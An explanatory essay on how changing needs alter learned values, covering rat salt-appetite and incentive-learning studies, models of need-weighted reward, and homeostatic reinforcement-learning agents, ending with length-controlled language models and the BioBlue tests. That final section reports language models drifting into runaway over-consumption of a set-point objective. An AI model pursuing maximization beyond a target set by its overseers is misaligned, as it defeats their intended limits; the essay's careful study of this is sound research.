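A value stored from past rewards goes out of date when the need behind those rewards changes. Suppose the forager needs water as well as food, and its field has a bush with 4 units of food and a spring with 5 units of water. Each unit of whatever the forager lacks earns a reward of 1, and each unit of the other earns 0.2. If the forager trained while hungry and stored a single value for each place, it would have learned 4 for the bush and 1 for the spring.

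When the forager becomes thirsty instead, the bush is worth only 0.8 to it and the spring 5, but the bush still has the higher stored value. If each trip moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward it brings, the forager makes 27 trips to the bush before the spring's stored value is higher. A forager whose values depended on its current need would go to the spring at once. Rats show both the delayed switch and the immediate one.

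### A lever that announced salt

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so an experimenter can create a salt shortage they have never felt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats received both solutions whatever they did. They learned to turn away from the salt lever and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

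After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that induce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever came out.

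The rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. They treated the other two levers as before, so general excitement doesn't explain the change. When the salt solution returned later that day, the rats stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, which researchers score as signs of liking, 40 times as much as on any earlier day. After five days with free access to salt, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, even though the rats hadn't tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

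In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Compared with rats in a normal state, rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt had about 18 times as much Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and more than five times as much in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Salt shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The paper's summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the activated regions, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The 21 rats were divided among four conditions, so each group was small, and Fos measurements can't show whether the activity caused the rats to approach the lever.

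Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found a similar effect with places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, rats short of salt preferred the one where they had drunk salt, and other rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. Reversing which rats were short of salt reversed the preferences.

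The need may not have been entirely new. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt, and that their feed probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they lack it, and applied this to a much stronger solution. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely than an innate one, but worth testing.

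The experiment also doesn't show whether the rats were responding to the salt in their bodies or to their bodies' signals about it. One of the drugs was a diuretic, which makes the body lose sodium, and together the drugs mimicked the hormonal signals of a deficiency. A forager might likewise respond to its gauge rather than to what the gauge measures.

### Rats that kept working at the old rate

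Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found the opposite pattern in experiments on incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good something is in a particular state of need. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have helped with thirst and dry pellets would not.

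Another group had previously received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, in sessions without a lever or chain. In the final test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had never pressed the lever while thirsty, so they must have combined what the earlier sessions taught them about sugar water with what they knew about the lever.

Changes in hunger had a similar effect. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, and rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry. Their pressing matched their new level of hunger only if they had eaten the food in that state before.

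Even basic hunger may need some learning. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes young rats that ate far too little after first going without food, then quickly learned to eat more. In another study, rat pups deprived of food didn't look for it unless they had encountered food while deprived before, and the same was true of water.

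### When each pattern appears

Balleine's rats showed both patterns within a single session. To eat, they had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but didn't open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In both groups, only the flap-opening had adjusted to the new need.

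Byrnes suggests that the answer depends on how soon the animal expects the food or drink. Food lay just behind the flap, but the lever was several seconds and several actions away from it. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the solution arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. A 1995 follow-up to Balleine's experiment supports this idea, because incentive learning mattered slightly for actions with almost immediate results and more for actions with distant ones.

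Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he took a bite.

Robinson and Berridge instead distinguish cues from actions. In their view, the salt lever brought back a memory of the salty sensation, and the rat's current state gave that sensation a new value. An animal deciding whether to act relies more on its memory of how good the result was. But opening a flap is an action, and that behavior changed at once. The distinction could hold only if something about the flap, such as the smell of food, acted as a cue.

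A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague looks like an exception to both explanations. Rats that had pressed a lever to reach a drink began pressing more as soon as they were short of salt, even though the drink was a walk away. But how much they pressed depended on how much salt water they had received in that cage, not on whether the lever had given them salt water or plain water. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made them expect salt and that pressing the lever was an obvious outlet for their excitement.

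Past experience also affects the result. When other experimenters used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats worked for it even though they had never drunk it while thirsty, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty. But long practice can make pressing so habitual that it continues even after the food has lost its value.

### Ways a need could change a value

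Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that connect needs to values, and these differ most over needs the animal has never felt.

| Mechanism | When a familiar need returns | When a need is new |
|---|---|---|
| One stored value for each situation | The value lags until new rewards correct it | The value lags |
| A learned rule that takes the need as an input | The choice changes at once | The choice depends on how the rule extends to unfamiliar inputs |
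| A separate value for each kind of reward, weighted by need | The value changes at once | The value changes at once, if the weight does |
| A predicted taste, judged by innate circuits | The value changes at once if the taste is imminent | The same |
| Reward as evidence about value | The estimate changes if the animal knows what the need implies | The estimate changes only if the animal can infer what the need implies |

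A single stored value fits the rats that kept pressing, but it predicts that the salt-deprived rats would avoid the lever until they tasted the solution again. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* notes that a separate policy for every state of need wouldn't solve this if the animal had to learn each one from rewards. The rats would have had no chance to train the policy for salt shortage.

A rule that takes the need as an input, like the forager's rule for eating when the gauge reads low, explains why having had sugar water while thirsty made such a difference. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield say it is reasonable to treat hunger as a fact about the environment, but harder to treat moods or moral attitudes that way, such as a vegetarian's view of a hamburger. This objection matters little for an artificial agent, because its designer can make any internal variable an input.

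Robinson and Berridge explain their result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), in which the brain's current state adds log κ to the learned reward. If the learned reward is −2, the total is −2 when κ is 1 and about +1 when κ is 20. To fit the experiment, κ has to rise for salt alone, since the rats didn't change their behaviour towards the other levers. Juechems and Summerfield object that this type of theory doesn't specify how the brain represents its internal state.

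### Reward bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, work out in full Millidge's idea of a separate value for each kind of reward. The animal learns a value Vᵢ(x) for each reward i in each situation x, using the prediction error

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

where x′ is the situation that follows. It then weights these values by its current needs, mᵢ:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

When thirst reverses the forager's weights, the bush's value falls from 4 to 0.8 and the spring's rises from 1 to 5, without any further trips. The salt lever could work the same way. If salt had a weight of −1 in training and +2 after the injections, the value of a lever that predicted one unit of salt would go from −1 to +2.

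This fits a set-point reward surprisingly well. If the drive is squared distance and the forager is d units short, food that supplies K units earns

d² − (d − K)² = 2dK − K²

The forager can learn K and K² at any level of hunger. To calculate the reward, it then only has to multiply K by 2d, which changes with its need, and subtract K². For a ten-unit berry eaten at 40 units, this gives 300, the same reward as before.

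The match fails when the forager looks several meals ahead, because eating changes d. If it expected to eat five berries in a row at a distant bush, its present weights would value them at 5 × 300 = 1,500, ignoring discounting. But eating all five would take it from 40 units to 90, so the true total would be 400 − 900 = −500. It would still stop eating at the right time, since its weights change with every bite, but it might walk much too far to reach a large bush.

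Each value is also accurate only if the forager keeps behaving as it did in training. Suppose a path forks, with berries on the left and a spring on the right, and a forager trained while hungry always turned left. It would learn that the start of the path leads to food but not water. If it later became thirsty there, reweighting those values wouldn't draw it towards the spring.

There is little evidence for the mechanism in brains. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that received juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. The researchers call this a preliminary test.

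Animals also seem to learn less about rewards they don't currently need. In one study, animals were trained while full on a cue that predicted food. When they were tested later, their dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if they had learned nothing. Millidge and colleagues account for this by multiplying each prediction error by the need. In their model, an animal that neither liked nor disliked salt would learn nothing about where to find it. The rats in the salt experiment could still learn because they strongly disliked the solution, so the multiplier wasn't zero.

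### Predictions about the body

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learned prediction. The first estimates how well things are going overall and is trained on whatever the animal found motivating in the past. The second kind concerns particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. These predictions go to innate circuits whose response to an expected taste depends on what the body lacks.

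On Byrnes's account, the salt lever made the rats predict the same salty taste before and after the injections, and only the circuits' response to that prediction changed. The rats need only predict the taste, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's animals receive reward for a food's estimated effect when they taste it.

The sugar-water lever was too far from the drink to produce a strong bodily prediction, so the rats relied on the general estimate, which had never been trained on sugar water during thirst. Byrnes concludes that their brains held all the information needed for a sensible choice, but in separate parts. One part could predict sugar water, and another was wired to make drinking attractive during thirst.

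The two experiments differ in their rewards as well as their timing, so the response to salt could also be a special case. A shortage of salt can be fatal, so natural selection would favor a built-in response to it. Byrnes has since qualified his claim that bodily predictions don't reach far into the future. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, even the distant prospect of eating it would presumably have made him feel sick.

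### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that animals don't aim at reward signals at all. They aim at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and treat reward signals as evidence about it. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but a person reaching for a cup is aiming at the cup.

Other evidence can then change what an agent wants without any new reward. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. A rational agent of this kind would have no reason to tamper with its reward signal, since that would only mislead it about what is valuable. But de Font-Reaulx acknowledges that ordinary learning will fail if the signals are systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the reward signal tracks sugar.

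Incentive learning fits this proposal easily, because drinking sugar water while thirsty provides new evidence of its value. The salt experiment is harder to explain. The rats' new bodily state could have changed their estimate of salt's value only if they already had some reason to connect that state with salt, and their experience had given them little or none. The connection would probably have to be innate, in which case Byrnes's circuits or something like them would explain most of the change.

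### What a policy-gradient agent would do

A standard policy-gradient forager can respond immediately to a need in only one of these ways, through a learned rule that takes the need as an input, and only if the designer includes the gauge in its observations. Its critic may store values that depend on the gauge, but the trained policy doesn't use them. After training, there is no reward formula left to evaluate a predicted taste, and nothing in the update rule makes the network treat reward as evidence of something else.

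When its energy falls to a familiar level, the forager should start eating at once, because it has learned from experience what to do in that state. It is therefore closer to the rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, even though its behaviour looks like that of the salt-deprived rats.

A need it has never felt is different. Give the forager a second gauge, s, for salt shortage, and let it drink from a salty pool with probability

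σ(b + v·s)

where b is its general inclination to drink and v is the weight on the gauge. Suppose it is never short of salt in training, so s is always zero, and drinking is always punished. REINFORCE changes v in proportion to s, so v never moves from its starting value. Meanwhile b falls, say to −3, and the forager drinks on 5% of its visits. When it first runs short and s becomes 1, the probability is σ(−3 + v). If v started near zero, the forager still avoids the pool.

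The result depends on how the designer codes the gauge. If the gauge reads −1 when the forager's salt supply is full and +1 when it is short, b and v cancel in the first shortage, as the two weights did when the always-hungry forager was first full. The forager then drinks on half its visits. This is an accident of the coding, because the forager would drink just as often if the pool were poisonous.

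A policy-gradient agent facing a new need should therefore behave like the rats that kept working at the old rate, not those that rushed to the salt lever. This prediction comes from applying the update rule to a very small policy, and a large network might generalize to new needs less predictably. The rats corrected themselves after experiencing the food or drink in the new state, but with frozen weights the forager could drink from the pool a thousand times without coming to prefer it. Even if it were still learning, it would have to drink before salt's new reward could change its policy, and it might drink on only one visit in 20.

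A designer could build an agent that behaves more like the salt-deprived rats. A Q-learning forager could learn a separate prediction for each need and choose between actions by weighting those predictions with its current gauge readings. Splitting PPO's critic into one value per need wouldn't be enough, because PPO's policy, not its critic, chooses the actions. If the Q-learning forager had learned in training which pool contained salt, it would go there the first time its salt gauge showed a shortage, whether or not the reading was correct.

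## What have artificial agents given set-point rewards been shown to learn?

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) tests a design close to that Q-learning forager. It compares two agents that each have to keep several variables at their set points. One agent uses a single deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, for all the variables. The other is modular, with a separate Q-learner for each variable. The modular agent learned from less experience and needed little of the random exploration that designers usually add. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* repeats the comparison in a variety of environments, and the modular agent again does better.

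Most research on set-point rewards measures how well the agents regulate. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) both measure this. In 2021, Laurencon and colleagues simulated an agent that learns continuously about its own body, and the 2024 paper describes a simpler one. Yoshida trained an agent whose food moves around, and Yoshida and Man trained pairs of agents.

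| Agent | Regulated variable | What the agent senses | Reward or cost | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurencon and colleagues, 2021 | Four resources in the body | Distance of each from its set point, fatigue and position | Total discounted deviation, as a cost | A learned model of the body and world, and a learned estimate of future deviation |
| Laurencon and colleagues, 2024 | Two resources in the body | Much the same | The same | The same |
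| Yoshida, 2025 | One energy level | Recent energy levels and the last action | 100 times the fall in squared distance, less a small cost for acting | PPO with a memory |
| Yoshida and Man, grid world | The agent's energy, and in some conditions its partner's | Its own energy and position, and in some conditions its partner's energy | 100 times the fall in drive | PPO with a memory |

In all of these set-ups, the agent's reading of its own body is never wrong, so the training runs can't show whether the agent learned to value the reading or the quantity it measures.

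### A goal partly written in by hand

The 2021 agent walks around a closed arena with four resources at fixed places. It starts out knowing nothing about how its body works. One network, f, learns to predict how each action will change the agent's body and surroundings. Another, J, learns to estimate the total deviation still to come. Apart from some random moves, the agent always picks the action a that gives the lowest value of

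d(ζ + f(ζ, a)Δt) + ∂J/∂ζ · f(ζ, a)

where ζ is everything the agent senses and Δt is the length of a step. The first term is the drive the agent expects after the step. The second is the rate at which the action would raise or lower its estimate of later deviation.

The 2021 agent's designers gave it the drive formula, d, in advance, and it uses the formula every time it acts. A forager trained with PPO has no such formula to use once training ends. The 2021 agent therefore seeks a low sensed deviation partly because its designers built it to, so its success is weak evidence about what a network learns to value from a reward.

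We can predict from this agent's design how it would behave in some of the tests that separate the possible goals. It senses only its distance from each set point, so if someone moved a set point, it would head for the new one. If its gauge stuck at a distance of zero, it would sense no need, however little of the resource it had left.

The agent did have to learn where to go. Laurencon and colleagues took the trained network J, set one resource to zero and the others to their set points, and plotted the deviation J predicted across the arena. It was lower near the resource that the agent lacked. They repeated this for each resource and got four different maps. Need is an input to J, so the agent's preferred place can change as soon as its need does.

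But these maps are tied to coordinates. The resources never moved in training, so location was a perfect proxy for food. If someone moved the food, J would at first lead the agent back to the old spot.

The 2024 agent had only two resources to regulate, with set points of 1 and 2. Early on, both levels fell below zero. This did not end the run, so the agent could learn from deprivation that would kill an animal. The first resource had begun to reach its set point by 6,000 iterations, and the second was approaching its set point by 8,000. By 14,000 iterations the agent's behaviour had levelled off, and it walked straight to whichever resource it was short of, though about 30% of its actions were still exploratory. It also kept learning throughout, so a change to its food would have tested the goals it already had together with whatever it learned after the change.

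### Skills that the reward never mentions

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) used deep reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls its own movements, and compared several set-point rewards from earlier research. Rewarding the fall in drive worked best. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion on larger problems.

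Two possible reasons follow from the formulas. The deviation penalty can make an early death attractive, and the fall in drive has a built-in baseline, which should make the updates less noisy. By contrast, Laurencon and colleagues recount that a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to regulation in a 2021 study by Yoshida's group.

The 2024 agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. This counts against a fixed appetite that ignores need, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that values stored energy from one that eats red things when its reading is low. Yoshida and colleagues also trained an agent with vision and found that what stood out to it in an image reflected what mattered for survival in its environment. This doesn't distinguish the two agents either, because a berry would stand out to both.

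Set-point rewards can also produce complex behaviour that the reward formula doesn't specify. Yoshida (2018) trained agents that learned to eat food and avoid poison. In simulations that Yoshida and colleagues review, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes an agent in Crafter, an open-ended survival game, that learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters to regulate its internal state.

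An agent that builds shelters might do so only while they protect its body, or it might have come to build them for their own sake, much as the agents trained among monsters kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. We can't tell which is true of the Crafter agent by watching it in its training environment, because shelters are usually useful there.

Sophisticated regulation doesn't show how an agent was trained either. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) calculated the best policies for simple worlds directly and used evolutionary algorithms to find networks for more complex ones. Its agents minimized a combination of deviation from the set points and the effort of moving, and they planned ahead when resources were sparse. An evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies whole networks that do well, rather than strengthening individual actions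 as REINFORCE does, so an account of values based on credit assignment would need a different explanation for these networks.

### Food that moves while the weights are frozen

No published experiment appears to have tested a network trained on a set-point reward by giving it a false gauge, a new set point or altered food and recording which of these it followed. Two come fairly close.

In a comparison of modular and single-network agents, the modular agent was more robust, meaning that it regulated better under a disturbance from outside its training conditions. Such a disturbance would reveal an agent's goal only if it also made two possible goals call for different actions.

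The other is Yoshida's experiment with moving food. The agent can rest or pull one of three levers. One lever gives food on 90% of pulls and the others give nothing. At each step, the food has a 1% chance of moving. The agent's energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 with each meal, and the agent dies if its energy is more than 1 unit from the set point of zero. It therefore needs a meal on about five steps in every twelve. If the food moves when the agent is at its set point, the agent has about 20 steps to find the new lever.

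Yoshida froze the weights at regular intervals during training and tested how long the agents survived. Agents that received only their current energy level usually died early, surviving only when the food happened to stay at one lever. Agents that also received their last action and had a memory lived much longer. They could find the food again after it moved, even though their weights were frozen.

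The last action matters because the policy picks its actions at random. An agent that detects its energy rising but has no record of which lever it pulled can't identify which one to pull again.

Yoshida suggests that the successful agents in effect worked out their own reward, which depends on two successive energy levels. Consistent with this, agents that received the last four levels did better than those that received one at a time.

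There is a simpler explanation, however, because the agent can find the food using only information about whether its energy has just gone up. The table gives the reward for a pull at two energy levels, leaving out the small penalty for acting.

| Energy before the pull | Food arrives: change in energy | Food arrives: reward | No food: change in energy | No food: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.07 | +6.5 | −0.05 | −5.3 |
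| +0.5 | +0.07 | −7.5 | −0.05 | +4.8 |

A rise in energy always means that the lever has food, but a positive reward means this only when the agent is below its set point. Above the set point, a positive reward means that the lever has no food. The change in energy is therefore the simpler clue, and an agent can use it without calculating the reward. An agent that takes its energy level into account will choose the same lever with either clue, so survival times can't show which one it used.

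Yoshida also trained a comparison agent that received the last reward as an input, and it quickly reached the longest possible survival time. An agent like this would suit the test with a lever that only delivers reward, because it could detect the reward. A researcher could freeze its weights, feed it a false reward after it pulls one of the three levers, and see whether it prefers that lever to the one with food.

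The food also moved during training, so the agents had practised following it. A harder test would keep the levers as they were but have one start delivering food that raises the energy reading without raising the energy itself.

### What it takes to help a partner

When Yoshida and Man let one agent observe another's need, the first agent rarely shared its food unless its own reward also depended on the partner's drive. Their earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), reports the same pattern in the same three kinds of environment.

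The reward in the simplest environment explains most of this. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and about 3.00 when it is Low, a difference of 2.94. At each step, an agent that doesn't receive food has a 10% chance of falling from High to Low. The table shows how far the expected drive after one step is above the minimum, so lower values are better. Where the partner's drive is included, it has half weight.

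| Own energy, partner's energy | Eat, own drive only | Pass, own drive only | Eat, partner's drive included | Pass, partner's drive included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 0 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| High, Low | 0 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Low, High | 0 | 2.94 | 0.15 | 2.94 |
| Low, Low | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 2.94 |

If only the agent's own drive counts, eating is best in every row, so seeing the partner's energy is useless. If the partner's drive counts too, passing is best in the second row, where the agent is well fed and its partner is not.

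Suppose the partner's drive counts toward the agent's reward, but the agent can't observe the partner's energy. The partner is certain to be High just after a pass, and the chance that it has become Low grows with each step the agent spends eating. If its own energy was still High, an agent that looked one step ahead would eat twice and pass on the third step, so it would help the partner on a schedule without tracking the partner's need.

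The trained agents behaved broadly as these calculations suggest. Agents that could see their partner, and whose reward included its drive, passed more selectively than those that couldn't see it, and were more likely to pass when the partner was Low. In the grid world, agents that couldn't see their partner fed it at many different energy levels, and its drive varied widely.

Helpers trained with the same coupled reward kept their partners alive whether or not they could observe them. But only helpers that could observe their partners could make their choices depend on the partner's condition, so only they could value the partner's energy in the sense used here.

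Yoshida and Man conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need this coupling to help others. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the result depends on how the reward treats the end of an episode. An episode ended if either agent starved. Under a drive-reduction reward, an agent already at its set point loses almost nothing when this happens, since it had little more reward to gain. If the designers had added a bonus for every step survived, the partner's death would have ended the bonus. An agent whose drive included only its own energy could then have learned to feed its partner in order to keep receiving the bonus.

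A third environment lets both agents move around a field and share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and a rare accident can put either agent in this state. In one recorded example, an agent fetched food for a partner that had run out of energy, which let the partner move again. The rescuer had trained in a world where such a rescue lowered its own drive. It may also have been concerned for its partner, but nobody tested whether it would have carried food to a partner that was already full and stuck for some other reason.

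### A reward based on a guess about the partner

In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man removed the helper's direct access to its partner's energy. Each agent instead displays an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers computed from its energy level by a fixed network that is the same in both agents. The helper trains a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels, then uses it to estimate its partner's energy. The reward includes the partner's estimated drive instead of its true drive.

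This makes the reward depend on a measurement that can be wrong. Yoshida and Man also ran a version with an untrained decoder, whose estimates came from random weights. The table gives the average episode length in the grid world, with the 95% confidence interval over 20 runs. In the first two rows, the helper either observes the raw expression or receives the decoder's estimate.

| What the helper has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
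|---|---|---|
| Sees the raw expression, own drive only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the estimate, own drive only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Partner's estimated drive in the reward, no view of partner | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Partner's estimated drive in the reward, sees the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Partner's estimated drive in the reward, sees the estimate | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

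A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would starve in about 330 steps, so the first two rows are what we would expect if it got almost no help. The trained decoder worked well when its estimate entered the reward. More surprisingly, the untrained decoder also led to far longer lives than no coupling. This did not happen in the simpler environment with only High and Low energy, and Yoshida and Man suggest that continuous energy levels may explain the difference.

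One possible explanation is that a random decoder acts as a misplaced set point. Suppose its estimate is zero when the partner's true energy is −0.4. The reward would then favour keeping the partner at −0.4, hungry but alive. If another random decoder gave zero only at −1.5, the reward would favour letting the partner starve. A mixture of such cases would produce a moderate average and a large spread, as in the table. The published results don't test this explanation, but recording the partner's average energy in each run would.

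If the explanation is right, these agents regulated the faulty decoder's estimate, and the partner's survival was partly luck. That would be evidence about what the reward selects for during training, but it wouldn't show how a helper trained with a good decoder would behave if the decoder later failed. With frozen weights, a failed decoder could affect only the helper that receives its estimate as an input. The helper that can't see its partner's state would behave as before.

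### Length as a set point in language models

Developers also use set-point rewards to control how much a language model writes. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each prompt asked the model to think for a certain number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce one at a time. The number varied from 100 to 4,000. The reward was

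r = 1[correct] − α|n* − n|

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the requested length, n is the actual length, and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 100 tokens costs 0.03, and missing it by 1,000 costs 0.3. The second term is a deviation penalty. The first is an ordinary reward for success.

This training differs from the forager's in two useful ways. First, the set point changes from one problem to the next and is given in the prompt. A policy that always aimed for one length would do badly, so training favours a policy that responds to the target itself. Second, the reward uses the true token count, but the model has no gauge that counts its tokens, so it has to estimate its length from whatever its network can extract from the text so far.

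The model's average output length was within about 3% of the length requested on mathematics problems. On other subjects, such as general knowledge and law-school admission questions, the error was 20% to 40%. It was largest when the prompt asked for long reasoning about questions that needed little.

The larger errors could arise because the model estimates the length of its response poorly. It might rely partly on features of mathematical work, such as how many steps it has checked, which would be less reliable for a question about law. Or it might estimate length well enough but also tend to stop once it has an answer, and this tendency would prevail more often on easy questions. Shard theory would predict this kind of conflict between two learned tendencies. Either problem would make the model stop early on an easy question with a large budget.

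The formula also implies a trade-off that could help distinguish a reward maximizer from a model that simply follows the requested length. Suppose the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens and the model needs 1,500 to check its answer. The extra 500 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.15. A reward maximizer would use them if they raised its chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points, while a model that valued only the length would stop at 1,000. The average error can't distinguish the two, because overruns on hard problems and early stops on easy ones can cancel out.

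Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the requested length as a maximum, which makes it less like a set point. A correct answer well under the maximum earns no less reward for being short, so the model has no reason to pad a finished answer.

### Models told about a set point

Pihlakas, who argues for giving AI systems several set-point objectives, has also helped build tests of whether they can pursue such objectives. One set uses small grid worlds, where an agent has to satisfy needs without overshooting. *BioBlue*, which Pihlakas and colleagues revised in February 2026, instead describes the task in text to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran the task 10 times, for 100 steps each time.

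The models often managed the task at first, but in some runs they later began to consume more and more, as if maximizing consumption had replaced the target as their goal. Once this started, they usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues think this resembles the runaway optimizers that worry AI safety researchers.

That reading is uncertain because the score also rewarded consumption itself, so a model that consumed too much may have been pursuing a part of the task it had been told about. Or a long record of its own earlier choices could have led it to continue a pattern. An experiment could test these explanations by removing the reward for consumption and, separately, hiding the earlier choices while still showing the current level.

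*BioBlue* also doesn't show what agents learn from a set-point reward, because its models were not trained on one. They only read about the score in a prompt, so any tendency to maximize came from their earlier training or from the text in their context. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so current systems may not fail in the same way.
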